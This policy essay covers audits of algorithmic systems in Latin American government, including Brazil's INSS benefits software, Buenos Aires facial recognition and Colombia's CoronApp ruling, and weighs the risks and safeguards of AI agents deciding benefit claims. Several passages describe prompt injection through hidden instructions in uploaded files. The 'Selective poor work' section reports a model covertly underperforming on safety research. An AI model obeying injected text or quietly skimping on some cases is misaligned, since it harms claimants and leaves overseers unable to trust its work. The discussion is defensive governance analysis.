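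Even auditors with money and expertise cannot always get access to a system. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link people's records across databases, but could not get access to it. Amnesty published its method and human rights findings instead.

### The CoronApp ruling

Colombia's Constitutional Court has since given outsiders a stronger claim to see how a public system works. Its ruling, *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), concerned CoronApp, a government app that collected health and other personal data from about 13 million people during the pandemic. In August 2020, Juan Carlos Upegui asked the National Digital Agency for the app's source code and change history.

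The agency refused to publish the code, arguing that doing so could expose users' data, that the app was still in development, and that the National Institute of Health owned the copyright. Upegui replied that source code is a set of instructions and contains no personal data. He also argued that the code of an app already in use could not be kept secret until some undefined final version was ready. Two lower courts sided with the agency.

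Colombia's transparency law requires a public body that withholds information to pass a harm test. The body must show that secrecy serves a legitimate aim and falls under an exception listed in the law, and that disclosure would cause a present, probable and specific harm that outweighs the public interest in access. The Court held that the agencies had not shown this. They could protect the users' database with passwords and access controls, and store it separately from the code.

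The agencies' security concern had some basis. The National University of Colombia told the Court that researchers had found at least one vulnerability in 84% of the code repositories they audited in 2020. Upegui answered that if CoronApp had such flaws, publication would help people find and fix them. The National Planning Department noted that phishing doesn't require the code, since it relies on deceiving users, for example with a copied logo. Universidad Externado cited Australia, which published the code of a similar app after a security review and removed some parts related to data storage. That approach seems better than refusing the whole request.

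The Court accepted that a meaningful explanation may sometimes be more appropriate than publishing the code, where full publication would create disproportionate risks to national security or reveal trade secrets. Public bodies must choose whichever option gives the most access without disproportionate harm to other rights. The Court also criticised the lower judges for accepting doubt about a technical matter as a reason to refuse access.

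According to the law firm OlarteMoure's *Algorithmic transparency*, the ruling ordered disclosure of CoronApp's code. But it came in February 2025, more than four and a half years after the request. By then the health ministry had taken over the app and turned it into a different one. The ruling came too late to help a public health researcher who wanted to correct CoronApp during the pandemic.

Code also has limits as evidence. For a fixed-rule system like INSS's, it could reveal a rule that refuses every mother who answers "no" to one question. For a trained model such as Sisbén's, an auditor would also need the model itself and records of the people it scored. The ruling helps auditors obtain code, but an agency can still object to releasing personal records, often with better reason than it has for withholding code.

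### From a ruling to rules

González Mejía and Chan Chan (2024) reviewed the law in five countries for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (*Towards Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector in Latin America*). They reported that Latin American regulations lacked the concept of algorithmic transparency, which they defined as the capacity of a system to be understood and audited by third parties. They thought existing rights to information and data protection could support it.

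On 30 September 2025, Colombia's inspector general (Procuraduría General de la Nación) and ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo) issued a joint directive on algorithmic transparency under one of the orders in the CoronApp ruling. *Estandares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (2025) requires public bodies to publish information about the algorithmic systems they use, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. They must also answer requests for source code with either the code or an explanation of it, and their contractors must follow the directive too.

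Letting an agency explain its code instead of releasing it is sensible when release would create real security problems. But the agency could then answer a precise question with a vague paragraph, and the person asking might need another lawsuit to get more. A useful explanation would at least state the rules or variables, the threshold for a decision and the known error rates.

Chile relies more on voluntary disclosure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, singles out Chile's public repository of government algorithms, which GobLab maintains. The transparency council found that disclosure on agencies' own websites is patchier. More detail has come out under the general transparency law, including the developers' report on the child-welfare model.

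In 2024, Mexico's government moved to close INAI, the independent institute responsible for transparency and data protection, while expanding digital government. González Mejía and Chan Chan had pointed to Mexico's data protection laws as a basis for algorithmic transparency, because those laws already imposed related duties on public bodies. Closing INAI removes the independent institute that oversaw those duties. When an agency refuses a citizen's request, someone outside the agency needs to review the refusal, and the CoronApp case shows how slow the courts can be.

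### Whether money is the main obstacle

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare for lack of funding, not capacity. They expect people to learn auditing and firms to open wherever someone requires audits and pays for them. They want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of grants and loans. That condition would bring work to Eticas, and Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithmic auditors.

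The authors' own record gives the argument some support. Small teams completed every Eticas audit and assessment, even where the data was poor, and each began because a development institution chose to pay for it. Requirements can also change behaviour quickly. In 2005, medical journals made registration a condition of publishing a trial, and registrations on the main US database tripled within two years. But Brazil's national AI plan allots less than 0.5% of its budget of about US$4.25 billion to oversight and governance, or at most US$21 million. The authors don't give the price of any of their audits, so it is hard to say how many this amount would fund.

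But lack of money doesn't explain what went wrong in the cases they describe.

| System | What the examiners had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Laura | Funding, the developer's consent, one hospital's records, publication | Treatment records, a known duty to act on the findings |
| Child-welfare model | Funding, broad access, the ministry's involvement | Publication of the report |
| Job-matching algorithm | A client, full matching records | Publication of the report |
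| Salta pregnancy model | A public description of the method | Direct access to the system |
| Sisbén IV | Public documents | Data and code |
| SRFP | A court order, the ministry's servers and logs | A working commission to follow up |

The two unreleased audits were funded, but the clients did not publish the results. Of the six systems in the table, only the SRFP was examined by people working for a body that could order the agency to stop. TCU can also issue binding orders to INSS. Apart from any such orders, auditors have repeated many of the same recommendations to INSS since 2020, and it has not carried them out.

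The dispute can't be settled from the table, because an audit that nobody funded would not appear in it. A lack of funding may well be the main reason so few audits begin, but access and publication seem to matter more once an audit is under way.

A funder could require both in its contract, as the paper proposes. Such a contract would not cover a ministry that pays for its own software, but the paper also proposes putting the same conditions into government purchases and budgets. New York City shows the risk of leaving such conditions unenforced. Its law requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias every year, yet the paper reports that fewer than 5% of covered employers published an audit.

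The paper also describes state capacity as "the binding constraint", meaning the ability of institutions to act on a system's output or an auditor's findings. This doesn't contradict its claim about auditors, but it means that paying for more audits could produce more reports that agencies can't or won't use.

### Systems nobody has examined

The audited systems are not representative of the rest. Laura's developer volunteered for an audit, which a company with a poor product would be less likely to do. The SRFP was examined because activists suspected abuse and sued. Eticas had publicly criticised the child-welfare system before auditing it. The audits may therefore make government systems look better or worse than they are, and we cannot tell which from the audits alone.

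Even the wider case studies could include only systems that someone had mentioned in public. García explains that the Derechos Digitales team found its cases through web searches, government publications and reports by international organisations and funding programmes.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard report finding material problems in every system they examined. These systems were not chosen at random, so the finding cannot be used to estimate how common such problems are. With random selection, finding serious faults in all of just five systems would give 95% confidence that more than half of all systems had them. Auditors also decide for themselves what counts as material, and those who sell audits have a reason to use a low threshold.

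A single audit can still prove that a failure is possible. The Buenos Aires examiners found people in the SRFP who were not on the examiners' lists of people the system could legally search for. That one case is enough to show that a legal limit on a database doesn't guarantee compliance. When similar faults turn up in unrelated systems, the next auditor has good reason to look for them first, but these findings don't show what share of systems have them.

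Estimating the share of systems with a serious fault would require a random sample. If auditors examined 60 systems drawn at random from a public register, they could estimate the share on that register to within about 13 percentage points. Agencies would have to be unable to refuse, because those with the worst systems would have the most reason to do so. If 20 of the 60 agencies refused and auditors found serious faults in half of the other 40 systems, the share for all 60 could be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

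## What changes when the system is an AI agent

The systems that auditors and courts have examined in Latin America apply fixed rules, or score and match people. An AI agent would handle a claim more like an official, by opening the file, looking things up, asking questions and deciding. That could fix some of the faults at INSS, but it would also weaken the checks that depend on knowing in advance what the software will do.

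### What governments were running in late 2026

The closest things to agents in public use in Latin America appear to be assistants on websites and messaging apps. Uruguay has at least two. The department of Flores launched one of them, Inés, on 30 July 2026, and people can reach it through a website or WhatsApp. GeneXus (2026), the company behind the technology, says Inés interprets each question in context and guides people through procedures. In two weeks Inés had more than 36,000 interactions and handled 59 procedures, according to Caras y Caretas' *Inés cumple dos semanas*, which mistakenly places it in the department of Florida. That is about one procedure per 610 interactions. An interaction may be a single message, so the ratio is weak evidence of how many people got what they wanted, but people probably used Inés mostly to ask questions.

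The department of San José had a similar assistant, Clara, running by the end of June. It takes complaints and answers questions about procedures (Casco Dabosio, 2026, *Intendencia presentó “Clara”*).

Uruguay's national government is still running trials. Agesic, the digital government agency, has tested access to state services through apps such as WhatsApp, according to la diaria's *Agesic prepara reglas para el uso de inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (2026). These tests may not have involved agents, since a menu of fixed replies can also run on WhatsApp. A state laboratory set up with Microsoft has finished three AI projects and has five under way, in areas including document processing, official procedures and pest detection (Barrios, *Gobierno uruguayo desarrolla ocho proyectos de inteligencia artificial*, 2026).

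Uruguay's rules were still a draft in late November, when residents of Flores and San José were already using their assistants. Magni (2026) reported in *Orsi firmará decreto para regular uso de la inteligencia artificial* that President Yamandú Orsi would sign a decree on AI in public administration. Under the decree, Agesic would open channels for questions and complaints.

Brazil has some systems in use and others planned. Fala.BR, the federal platform for complaints and requests, now sorts citizens' messages automatically, according to Digital Watch's *Brazil expands AI in public services through Fala.BR reform*. This is classification, not the work of an agent. An OECD database entry, *GOV.BR Chatbot* (2026), describes a more ambitious tool that is meant to use language models and connect to government systems. INSS has an assistant called Helô, which talks to claimants but does not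 decide their claims. A private Brazilian firm, WideLabs, supplies the models for its new version, according to Queiroz's *WideLabs questiona IA soberana do Serpro*.

It is less clear whether government agencies in Chile, Argentina and Colombia use AI agents. *Gobierno Agéntico* (2026), an opinion column in Chile's El Mostrador, calls for democratic control of a move to "agentic government", but it argues about where government is going and doesn't show that any agency runs an agent. *Inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (Dergarabedian, 2026), an article on an Argentine news site, covers a report that found plans across the region but trouble with skills, actual adoption and data sharing. An agency in any of these countries could also be using an agent without much public notice.

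International organisations disagree somewhat about how far governments have adopted AI agents. Ommundsen (2026), of the World Economic Forum, writes that governments have increasingly adopted agents for public services but still struggle to use them responsibly. However, the article's opening example, a citizen applying for housing benefit, is hypothetical. IDB's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) describes delegation to agents as something governments "could" do. The OECD (2025) studied 200 uses of AI in government and found that many initiatives were still pilots. Outside Latin America, Estonia is upgrading its chatbot Bürokratt so that a language model can query public databases to answer complicated questions. Rystrøm and colleagues call it an early vision of an agentic system.

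There is therefore no audit of an agent deciding benefit claims in Latin America to compare with the audits of INSS. The comparison has to be based on how the older systems failed and how agents work.

### A maternity claim handled by an agent

Suppose INSS gave its maternity claims to an agent, and a claimant called Ana has stopped work to look after her baby and will return in four months. She answers "no" to the question about leaving work, because she hasn't left her job, and uploads a letter from her employer under "other documents". The software INSS used in 2022 would have refused her claim because of that answer and ignored the letter.

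An agent could read the letter, look up Ana's employment record in the CNIS and find that her answer conflicts with both. It could then write to her and ask whether she is currently working. If she replies that she isn't, the agent could check whether she was insured at the time of the birth, calculate the amount, write the decision and order the payment.

The evidence from the internal auditors' sample is a strong argument for agents. Of 261 automatic refusals, 110 were based on answers that conflicted with the claimant's own documents or the CNIS. An agent that opened the file would have had reason to ask about the conflict in each of those cases. Some claimants would still not have been entitled to the benefit, but INSS would have refused them for the correct reason.

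The agent could also write a better letter. If Ana's contributions fell short, it could list the missing months and tell her which payslips would prove she had contributed in them. INSS's pre-written text rarely included such details.

Rystrøm and colleagues note that a language model's explanation may not reflect the actual basis of its decision, and that people may find it convincing anyway. This matters less if the letter gives Ana a fact she can check against her payslips, such as a month with no recorded contribution, because she can do that without knowing how the model reached its decision. If she is told only that the agent "considered all the evidence", neither she nor an appeal board can test the explanation.

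The agent's questions and advice could also mislead Ana. New York City launched a chatbot to guide business owners through local rules, and it wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the error to too little testing on the subject before launch. If an agent told Ana that she didn't need to send a payslip, and then refused her for not sending it, she would be worse off than with a form that gave no advice.

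Reading documents also creates risks that don't arise with software that never opens them. A forged employer's letter may well deceive an agent, and someone could hide text in an uploaded file that instructs the agent to approve the claim or reveal other people's data. INSS would need to guard against both risks before letting an agent order payments.

### Twenty steps at 98% each

Ana's claim might take an agent twenty steps, counting each document, database query, message and calculation. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that it gets all twenty right is

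0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About a third of the files would contain at least one error. That share would fall to 18% if the agent got 99% of its steps right, and to 2% at 99.9%. To match the 10.94% of automatic refusals that TCU found to be wrong in early 2024, the agent would need to get about 99.4% of its steps right.

The 98% figure is an illustration. Rystrøm and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents do administrative tasks, and that it is hard to predict which tasks an agent will do reliably. So a good score on programming or office work wouldn't be enough to set the figure for maternity claims.

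The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Ana's file is simple, with one employer and one letter, but the file of a woman with three part-time jobs, a name change and a gap in her contributions gives the agent trouble at many steps. Errors therefore tend to cluster in the same files, and fewer files are affected than if errors were independent. The table keeps average accuracy at 98% per step and changes only how errors are distributed across files.

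| How errors fall across twenty-step files | Files with no error |
|---|---|
| No file ever has more than one | 60% |
| Independently | 67% |
| Mostly in one difficult file out of ten | 82% |
| Always in the same 2% of files, at every step | 98% |

The third row assumes 99.5% accuracy per step on the easy files and 84.5% on the difficult ones. The overall result is much better than 67%, but only about one difficult file in thirty is completed without an error. People with complicated working lives would bear more than three-quarters of the mistakes, which an average would not show.

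An agent may also correct its own mistakes. If it misreads the date on Ana's letter and then finds a different date in the CNIS, it can check the letter again. If it corrected half of its errors, independently of one another, its effective accuracy per step would rise from 98% to 99%, and 82% of files would have no errors left. Some errors, such as a misspelt street name in a letter, also wouldn't affect the decision. The 67% is therefore a poor estimate of how many decisions would be right.

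But an early mistake can also lead to a wrong decision even if the agent handles every later step correctly. Suppose the agent misreads the baby's date of birth at the third step. It then checks the CNIS for the wrong months, correctly finds that Ana was working then, and correctly concludes that someone working in those months can't receive the benefit. A tester who scored each step given the steps before it would mark nineteen of the twenty correct, or 95%, even though the file ended in a wrongful refusal.

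The same model would also handle every claim. If it misreads a type of employer's letter, every claimant with such a letter may get the same wrong answer, much as every woman who answered "no" did in 2022. The same mistake by one official would affect only the claims that official handles.

### Which earlier failures grow and which shrink

The table takes the main failures in the Latin American record and gives the likely effect of replacing the system with an agent.

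| Earlier failure | With an agent | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored documents and unclear questions (INSS) | Shrinks | The agent can read attachments and ask again |
| Refusals without usable reasons (INSS) | Shrinks if the reasons are accurate | It can write about the particular case |
| Errors in source databases (SRFP) | Shrinks a little | It can compare records, if it has access to them |
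| A misleading test target (Chile's child risk model) | Carries over | Testers may still reward agreement with past decisions |
| Contaminated test data (Salta) | Carries over | A closed file may contain the decision that the agent is supposed to reach |
| Changes without senior approval (INSS) | Grows | Behaviour can change when nobody edits a rule |
| Scenarios that nobody wrote down (INSS) | Grows | No complete list is possible |
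| Hurried human review (INSS) | Grows | Each claim gives the reviewer more to check |
| Data requests with no recorded purpose (SRFP) | Grows | The agent chooses what to look up |
| Counting automated decisions instead of correct ones (INSS) | Unchanged | Managers choose the target |
| An oversight commission that did no work (SRFP) | Unchanged | Legislators have to do the work |
| Auditors without access (Sisbén IV) | Grows | An outside supplier may control the model |
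| Unpublished audits (Chile's child risk model) | Unchanged | The client decides whether to publish |

These judgments apply to a well-designed agent with access to the claimant's file. An agency could easily lose the improvements in the first three rows, for example by telling the agent to refuse any claim that needs a follow-up question.

### Behaviour that no list describes

INSS's auditors were able to count the scenarios in the system, and found 623. An agent might instead have a single instruction on this point, such as "establish whether the claimant has stopped working, and ask her if it is unclear". Nobody can list in advance everything the agent will do with that instruction. If Ana mentions that she sold a few cakes to neighbours last weekend, the agent has to decide whether that counts as work, whether to ask how much she earned, and whether to tell anyone.

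Instructing an agent in plain Portuguese is an improvement in one respect, because a policy official can read the instructions and object to them. Nobody could do that with INSS's undocumented scenarios. But INSS's rules are fixed, so it could still document what its system does if it assigned people to the job. An agent's written instructions show what the agency wanted, but they don't settle what the agent will do.

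Testing has to fill that gap, and it is harder with an agent. INSS could test a fixed rule by running last year's claims through it and comparing the results with officials' decisions. But last year's files only contain replies to the questions officials asked. If the agent asks Ana a question they didn't, such as when she last worked, the files won't contain her answer. Testers would need people, or another model, to play the claimants, and the results would depend on how well they imitated real claimants, who misunderstand questions, reply weeks late and send photographs of the wrong page.

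The agent may also treat the same file differently on different runs, so a single test run, which is enough for a fixed rule, may miss a fault. If the agent wrongly refused Ana's claim one time in ten, one run of her file would have a 90% chance of missing the fault. Testers would need 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Updates from the supplier

Someone at INSS added the maternity rule, and it did harm because nobody senior had to approve it. An agent's behavior can change even when INSS leaves its instructions the same, because the supplier can replace the underlying model. The new version may be better on average and still handle Ana's "no" differently.

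A small change in a model's behavior can affect many people. If conflicts like Ana's were as common among all of INSS's 280,231 automatic refusals in the first half of 2025 as in the auditors' sample, about 118,100 people would have needed a follow-up question. Suppose the agent asked it in 95% of such cases with one version of the model and in 80% with the next. About 17,700 more people would lose the chance to clear up the conflict, and no document at INSS would record a change of policy.

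An agency may not know which model it depends on. According to Queiroz, WideLabs told the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo in 2024 that it had built Amazônia IA by refining existing models, but did not disclose which large model it had started from. WideLabs argued that training a large model from scratch would be financially unworkable, which is reasonable for a small firm. But a government assistant could then inherit a fault from an original model whose supplier the government has never dealt with. An auditor reviewing Ana's refusal three years later may also find that the supplier has withdrawn the version that decided her claim, so nobody can run her file again.

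### Six interviews about oversight in Germany

Approval procedures usually begin when someone in the agency starts something new, so they tend to miss such updates. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials in six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) about how their organisations supervise digital projects.

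Officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which can have considerable power, including a veto over a project. Project staff consult these units when they start a project, process a new kind of data, move to a new stage or add a feature. After approval, oversight generally stops. A supplier's update to the model behind Ana's agent is none of these events, so by the officials' account nobody would have a reason to consult the data protection unit.

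Relations between project teams and oversight units were often adversarial, and some officials said they scaled back projects before showing them to the units. Established oversight generally existed only where a law required it, and only one official named an AI oversight body with formal authority. Staff outside the digital units were busy and had few technical skills, so they saw supervising imperfect software as an extra burden. Projects went better where oversight specialists sat on the same steering team as the people doing the work.

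Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents would make three existing problems worse. Oversight would have to continue after launch, staff would need to understand both the subject and the technology, and departments would have to coordinate because an agent works across their boundaries. The researchers want to move much of the supervision to the departments that use the agent, while keeping some central control. That makes sense for Ana's claim, since someone who knows maternity pay is more likely than a cybersecurity officer to notice a bad decision. But it gives the work to the staff with the least time for it, and the researchers warn that the technology may influence the staff overseeing it.

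Six interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers found all six officials through an AI course that the lead author coordinates, and people who take such a course are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. German agencies also have their own administrative traditions. Most importantly, the officials described oversight of existing digital projects, and the researchers inferred what would happen with agents, so the study is useful for identifying where an approval process might fail but doesn't test whether it would.

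### Reviewing twenty steps instead of one decision

When a fixed rule refuses a claim, the official reviewing it can check one question, such as whether the claimant really kept working. When an agent refuses a claim, the refusal may look sound even though the agent made a mistake sixteen steps earlier. If the agent misread the claimant's birth date, the decision letter will be consistent with everything else the agent wrote. The reviewer has to open the birth certificate to find the error, and the letter gives no reason to open it.

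Checking all twenty steps at a minute each would take twenty minutes. Doing this for the 280,231 automatic refusals in the first half of 2025 would take about 93,400 hours, or occupy 100 full-time officials for six months. A ten-minute check would need 50 officials. Officials with targets for the number of files they finish would be under pressure to read the agent's summary and approve it.

A log makes the work possible, and an agent could do better here than INSS's software, which seldom put all the required extracts in the file. An agent can save each document it opens and each reply it receives as it works. But the log must come from the software that carries out the agent's actions, because the agent's own account might leave something out.

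Some errors cause harm before anyone reviews the decision. Suppose the agent wrongly treats Ana as ineligible to combine maternity pay with another benefit and suspends that benefit while it processes her claim. An official who later overturns the refusal can get the money paid, but Ana may already have missed her rent. INSS's deadline tool did something similar on a small scale when it cancelled claimants' medical examinations. An agent with permission to act in more systems could cause this kind of harm in more ways, which is why Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agencies need to monitor agents while they work and be able to intervene.

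### Access to many databases at once

To settle Ana's claim without contacting her, the agent needs her employment record, the baby's birth registration, her other benefits and perhaps her family's entry in the Cadastro Único. A system with fixed rules looks up the same fields for everyone, so a lawyer can check the list once, but an agent decides what to look up as it works on each case. If it finds two women with Ana's name, it might open the other woman's record to tell them apart. That may be justified, but the other woman never made a claim and won't be told that her record was opened.

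The Buenos Aires security ministry made 9.9 million data requests through a connection that did not record their purpose. A government body using an AI agent could require it to state a reason for every query. Because the agent would write those reasons itself, someone would still have to check a sample of them against the files.

Wide access also means that one fault can expose more data. In April 2026 a security incident involving the Meu INSS app exposed about 2.8 million taxpayer numbers, according to Itabira Online's *Vazamento de dados no INSS atingiu 2,8 milhões de CPFs* (2026). INSS had first put the total at about 2 million. About 98% of the numbers belonged to people who had died, but some 52,000 living people were affected. No AI agent is known to have been involved. An attacker who took control of an agent that could read four registers could obtain much more about each person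 than a taxpayer number.

The people with access may include contractors. Dataprev, which builds INSS's systems, is opening the development and maintenance of federal systems, including AI, to private firms accredited by six international suppliers. Queiroz requested documents on how Dataprev would supervise the firms' access to government data, but Dataprev did not provide them (*Dataprev amplia terceirização de TI e IA, mas deixa fiscalização sem esclarecimentos*). The tender contains security obligations, but it is unclear how Dataprev will enforce them.

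An agency can't remove this risk just by denying the agent access, because without the employment record the agent couldn't have noticed that Ana's answer was wrong. Each extra register the agent can read may prevent some wrongful refusals but exposes more people if something goes wrong, so somebody has to weigh the two for each one.

### What an agent would leave unchanged

If INSS judged an agent as it judged its fixed rules, by the share of claims decided, the agent could meet the target by refusing people quickly. Better software would not correct the target and may even make it easier to reach, because an agent can decide the complicated claims that fixed rules had to pass to officials.

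Many agencies would have little other information. Cetic.br found that 63% of Brazil's federal bodies collect statistics on the use of their digital services and 56% measure satisfaction. Among state bodies, the shares are 47% and 33%. Satisfaction is also an unreliable measure of an agent's work, since Ana might be pleased with a polite, prompt exchange without realising that it left her with less money than she was due.

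Chatbots make it easier for claimants to write appeals, but appeals would continue to miss some errors. Reviewing a random sample of decisions would still give an estimate of the error rate, whether a rule, an official or an agent had made them.

### Selective poor work

Unlike a fixed rule, an agent can also put less effort into some cases than others. "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A fixed rule may be unfair, but it applies the same conditions to every claim.

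Benefit claims are very different from safety research, and agents may never behave this way when handling them. If one did, it might read every page of Ana's file but only skim the papers of a farm worker with thirty years of scattered jobs. INSS would then write to the farm worker that it had found no proof of the missing years, and it would send the same letter after a careful search that found nothing.

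Officials also handle some claims worse than others. At INSS, their targets gave them a reason to choose a quick refusal, and TCU could identify that reason by looking at how INSS counted their output. With an agent, managers might not know which claims to suspect. An overall error rate wouldn't help them much, because 3,000 extra wrongful refusals of rural workers would raise the rate for 280,000 refusals by only about one percentage point, which is no larger than the margin of error for a sample of 3,700 cases.

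## What a government deployer can require, and at what cost

An agency that buys an AI agent can set most of the safeguards through its internal rules and its contract with the supplier. Some of these safeguards have worked in other fields or with older systems, while others are supported only by good arguments. All of them take staff time or slow decisions, and delays hurt people who are waiting for money.

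### A named official for each ground of refusal

Nobody senior had to approve the INSS rule that refused mothers over one unclear question. An agency that uses fixed rules can remedy this by having a named official sign every rule that can end in a refusal. An AI agent has no complete list of rules to sign, but the agency can list the grounds on which the agent may refuse a claim. For maternity pay, an official might approve "not insured at the time of the birth" and specify which records prove it. Ordinary software between the agent and the benefit system would block any refusal that lacked an approved ground or the required proof, and send the file to staff.

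The agent could still misread a record and cite an approved ground to exclude someone who is entitled. So the official should also sign an estimate of how many entitled people each ground will exclude. The approval should lapse when the supplier replaces the model.

INSS's history offers limited support for requiring a signature. INSS almost stopped refusing the disability benefit over declared work once it and two ministries changed the rule. So senior officials can stop a bad rule quickly, but nobody has tested whether requiring a signature would have prevented it.

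Requiring a signature can also make officials too cautious. An official blamed for wrongful refusals but not for delays has a reason to sign almost nothing. The agency could reduce this problem by also holding that official responsible for waiting times.

### Automatic grants, with refusals left to staff

An agency could let the agent grant Ana's maternity claim but leave any refusal to an official. The agent would still read her letter, check her employment record and assemble the file. The official would record a preliminary view before seeing the agent's proposal, because people make better use of an algorithm's advice that way.

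The evidence for this division of work is mixed. Officials made every reversal that INSS's internal auditors found in their sample, but the federal court of accounts (TCU) found that officials wrongly refused claims slightly more often than software did. An official whose pay or rating depends on how many files they finish may confirm the agent's proposal without checking it. The agency could measure this by slipping in files that it knows deserve a grant and counting how many the officials catch.

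Leaving refusals to staff makes people wait, though it can still save time for those whom the agent would have refused wrongly. Suppose such a claimant would otherwise appeal and win after 278 days, the average wait at the appeals board. An official's decision adds *d* days and catches the error with probability *c*. If the official misses it, she still has to appeal. Her expected wait is then *d* + (1 − *c*) × 278 days, which is shorter than 278 days whenever

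d < c × 278

If officials catch half the errors, the check saves time for a wrongly refused claimant who would have appealed, as long as it adds fewer than 139 days. Those who would never have appealed gain much more. Claimants with no right to the benefit wait longer and are still refused.

Checking automatic refusals would also slightly lengthen the wait for everyone else in the queue. Spending ten minutes on each of INSS's automatic refusals would occupy about 50 full-time officials. If a full decision takes an hour, those officials could instead decide about 46,700 claims in six months, or 3% of the 1.55 million waiting in July 2026. That seems acceptable in exchange for having a person decide every refusal, provided the officials don't work under targets that reward confirming refusals.

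### An error rate beside every volume target

INSS measured how many claims its software decided, but not how many it decided correctly. Reviewing about 3,700 randomly selected refusals would give their error rate to within a percentage point. The agency could publish that rate beside the number of claims decided, and decline to raise its volume target while the rate is above a set limit.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend evaluations that compare an agent with the staff who now do the work, and they want those staff to help design the evaluations. At INSS, this would mean including officials' decisions in the same sample as automated ones and having reviewers judge both without knowing who or what made them.

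Random samples are slow to detect a change in the model. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 11% to 13% after an update, officials would have to review about 4,100 decisions from each version. Running the same stored files through both versions and reading only those with different outcomes takes less work. If 3% of 10,000 files differed, officials would read 300. Some of those differences would be due to chance, since an agent's output can vary between runs. The comparison would also miss any mistake that both versions make, so the agency needs the random sample as well.

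TCU has shown that sampling can measure errors. There is less reason to expect that measuring errors will reduce them, because INSS has sampled its officials' decisions for years and the share needing no correction hardly changed during 2025. A limit on the volume target would at least give managers a reason to care about the sampling results.

### A hearing before a harmful decision

The claimant often knows the fact that would change the decision. Before refusing Ana's claim, the agent could tell her that her form conflicts with her employment record and give her ten days to explain. INSS's internal auditors found many refusals in which such a message could have alerted the claimant to a similar conflict.

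Nobody knows how many of those claimants would have resolved the conflict if asked. INSS could find out by sending a question to a random half of the claimants it proposes to refuse, before it decides, and comparing how many people in each half eventually receive the benefit. Until an agency runs such a trial, the main argument for a hearing is that asking costs less than an appeal.

Delaying a new claim by ten days does little harm, because Ana isn't receiving the money yet. Paying an existing benefit until a hearing ends is harder to justify, because the state may not recover what it pays to people who turn out not to qualify. But stopping payment before the hearing can leave an entitled person unable to pay her rent, and the state can bear a month's mistaken payment more easily than she can go a month without income. An exception for recorded deaths would be reasonable.

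Some people won't answer, and their silence shouldn't count as proof against them. An official should decide their claims on the evidence in the file. The digital rights group EFF also recommends that people keep the right to use physical documents instead of digital ones. That would help claimants like Josélia de Brito, who can't read the messages an agent sends.

Before taking anyone into custody, police could ask the court to compare the person with its own file, since they can't give a fugitive ten days' notice of a stop. In Buenos Aires, an early check might have spared Guillermo Ibarrola six days in a cell, because the real suspect was older.

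### Technical limits on data, with logs kept elsewhere

The Buenos Aires security ministry requested data on millions of people without a recorded purpose. The agency could give an agent a temporary credential for each claim, because a written rule telling it to open only relevant records would do little to prevent such requests. The credential for Ana's claim would open only the registers approved for maternity pay, only for her and her baby, and would expire when the claim closed.

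The registers themselves would enforce the limit, so instructions hidden in an uploaded letter couldn't extend it. Developers do overlook this kind of attack, known as prompt injection. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an AI platform for farmers in Kenya and India that had no structured defences against it, although its developers had put serious work into checking the platform's answers.

The agency should also send a copy of every query to an outside body as it happens, so that nobody inside the agency can alter the record. In Argentina, examiners could count the ministry's requests because RENAPER, the national registry of persons, had kept its own record of them, whereas the ministry's servers had anonymous accounts and gaps that suggested deletions. But the volume of requests came to light only after a judge demanded RENAPER's record, so someone should also be required to read the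 log regularly.

Tight limits will sometimes stop the agent from solving a problem, such as when two women have the same name. An official would then have to approve a wider search, which takes time. The outside log also creates a privacy risk, because it shows who has dealt with which parts of the state. The log should hold identifiers and reasons rather than the contents of each record.

Schmitz and colleagues point out that many public bodies still use old systems and partly manual processes, so a deployer can't assume that oversight tools will capture every step. If a clerk carries a paper file to another department, the agent's log won't include what happens there.

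### No operation until the oversight body meets

Buenos Aires ran its facial recognition system for almost a year before the city's ministry and Ombudsman agreed on an audit, and the legislature later failed to set up a working commission. A government can avoid this by allowing a system to start only after its oversight body has members, staff and access to the records, and has held its first meeting. An agency deploying an AI agent could write this condition into the contract and pay the supplier no operating fee until it is met.

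The courts imposed a similar condition on the city after the fact. It has been effective at keeping the system off, as it still was in August 2026, but it has not produced a working commission in four years. The condition therefore protects people from an unsupervised system but can't be relied on to create supervision.

If legislators never appointed the commission for a benefits system, claimants would keep waiting in a queue that an agent might have shortened, and a party opposed to the system could block it by doing nothing. One solution would be to give the commission's job to an existing body, such as the Ombudsman or the court of accounts, if legislators miss a deadline. The full condition makes most sense for systems that can get someone stopped by police or cut off their income, and an assistant that only explains procedures doesn't need a commission.

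### Audit and publication as conditions of payment

The clients for two audits in the region never released the reports. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want contracts to require independent, published evaluations, paid for out of the deployment budget. They know of no major funder of AI in international development that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, which sets safeguards for projects the bank finances, doesn't mention AI.

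Other fields provide the best evidence that such conditions work. Medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which made it harder to hide disappointing results. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a positive outcome fell from 57% before mandatory registration to 8% afterwards, though other changes in trials over the same period may explain part of the fall. When research funders tied payment to making papers free to read, compliance passed 80%.

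New York's law on hiring software has had much less effect. Few employers published the bias audit it requires, and those that did reported results within acceptable limits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that software can pass the law's aggregate test and still fail a particular group at a particular stage of hiring. A government should therefore withhold part of the contract payment until the audit report is public, and specify in the contract what the auditor must measure. For Ana's agent, the measurements would include the error rate for each ground of refusal and for groups such as rural workers.

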